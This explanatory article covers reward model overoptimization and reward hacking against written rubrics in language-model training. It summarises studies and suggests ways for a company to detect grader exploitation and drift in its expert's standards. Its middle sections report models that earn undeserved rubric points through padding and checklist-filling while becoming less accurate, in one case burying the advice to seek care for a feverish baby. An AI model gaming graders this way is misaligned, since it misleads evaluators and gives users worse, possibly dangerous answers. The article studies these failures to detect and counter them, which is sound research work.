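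Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers against the small models, and tracked the large model's score as the "true" quality. It rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. When the method was to write *n* answers and keep the best, true quality followed

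R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the scorer. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, *d* is about 3.2 and a third of the peak gain is lost. Larger reward models and more data generally allowed quality to climb higher. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*.

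Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. That would rule out training one for most single experts, but the experiment used GPT-3 models, and today's reward models start from far more capable ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in models trained directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

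### Training against a written rubric

Recent experiments show that models can exploit written rubrics, even though these might seem safer than reward models because people can read them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with another model awarding points for each criterion. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the points.

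GPT-4o mini, used as the grader, gave many undeserved points, often for answers that contained only one of two things a criterion required. Among medical criteria that the model was newly credited with meeting, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better grader didn't solve the problem with the rubric itself. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding faults. They haven't shown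 that this imbalance caused the decline, but it is plausible. An editor's list of principles could easily have the same imbalance, since it is easier to say what a good article contains than to list every way to spoil one.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

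The researchers tested the incentive directly by editing the original model's answers. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When they grouped the same criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it, training recovered about a third of the loss. Adding conditions that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care, raised the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below its starting point. An editor's rubric could similarly give no credit for reporting if any detail is invented, so that three vivid details can't make up for a false one.

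The damage depends on the subject. On writing tasks, two LLM judges without a rubric almost always picked the trained model. That is encouraging for a publication, but the judges may favor the same qualities the rubric rewards, and no editor checked their choices.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

Another approach is to extend the rubric during training, since nobody can foresee every trick. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called OnlineRubrics. For each question, the program takes eight answers from the model in training and eight from an earlier version of it. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs, looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into new weighted criteria. The program removes duplicates, adds about eight new criteria to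 the human-written ones, and uses the longer list for the next training step. One new criterion rewarded answers that avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", the sort of padding that fixed rubrics encourage.

The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on two benchmarks:

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
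|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| New criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| New criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The biggest gain over fixed human-written rubrics was 8.6 percentage points, on AlpacaEval. After adjusting for answer length, the gain was at most 3.5 points, so longer answers probably account for much of the original gain. With the same adjustment, the fixed rubrics' entire 16-point gain over the untrained model disappears. On a test of difficult science questions, where length doesn't help, the method raised accuracy from 36.2% to at most 38.1%.

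Comparing answers worked better than having o3-mini read one answer at a time, which reached 48.1% on AlpacaEval. But o3-mini decided which differences were good, so each new criterion may have moved the rubric a little further from what its original writers valued. A company could let a model find the differences and ask its editor which ones she cares about. Rezaei and colleagues didn't test this, but it would take her only a few minutes per batch and would draw her attention to faults that didn't exist when she gave her first interview.

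### When to consult the expert again

The clearest reason to go back to the editor is that the score is rising but her own blind verdicts don't show the same improvement. She can't judge every batch, so between her reviews the team needs warning signs that take less effort to check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from a different company to regrade the model's answers every 20 training steps, and watched for a growing gap between the two judges' scores. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a rubric score can fall steadily while the total rises, so it is worth plotting each criterion separately. Another warning sign is that drafts keep getting longer.

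These warnings also apply to a company that never trains a model. Picking the highest-scoring of 50 drafts is a form of optimisation, and so is rewording a prompt until its output passes the judge. Writers who run every article through an automated editor before filing may also learn how to get their work past it.

The company may also have reasons to consult her that don't involve scores. It may have switched to another model, which may interpret the same principles differently, or started covering a subject that none of her judgments were about. Her principles may repeatedly conflict over which draft is better, or she may keep making a correction that none of them covers.

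Consulting the expert again only helps if her standards haven't dropped. An editor who reads model drafts every day may come to accept things she would once have rejected. No published study seems to have followed experts long enough to test this. Zhang, Wang and Chen say one possible reason ratings were higher in their second round is that raters had adapted to AI-generated ideas, but they couldn't separate this from growing familiarity with the rating form. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated model answers over three rounds tended to reward length and the number of references, even when the references weren't credible. They may have judged that way from the start, so this is weak evidence that reading the answers lowered their standards.

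A company can check whether its own editor has become more lenient by recording which drafts she would publish. Pairwise comparisons won't show this, because leniency toward both drafts cancels out. Suppose the company keeps 20 model drafts that she accepted in the first month and 20 that she rejected, and mixes them in with new ones six months later. Ordinary slips should go about equally in both directions. If she reverses ten verdicts and nine of them change from "reject" to "accept", chance is an unlikely explanation. A colleague who rarely reads model drafts should judge the same 40 both times. If only the editor has become more lenient, her earlier verdicts are probably the better guide.
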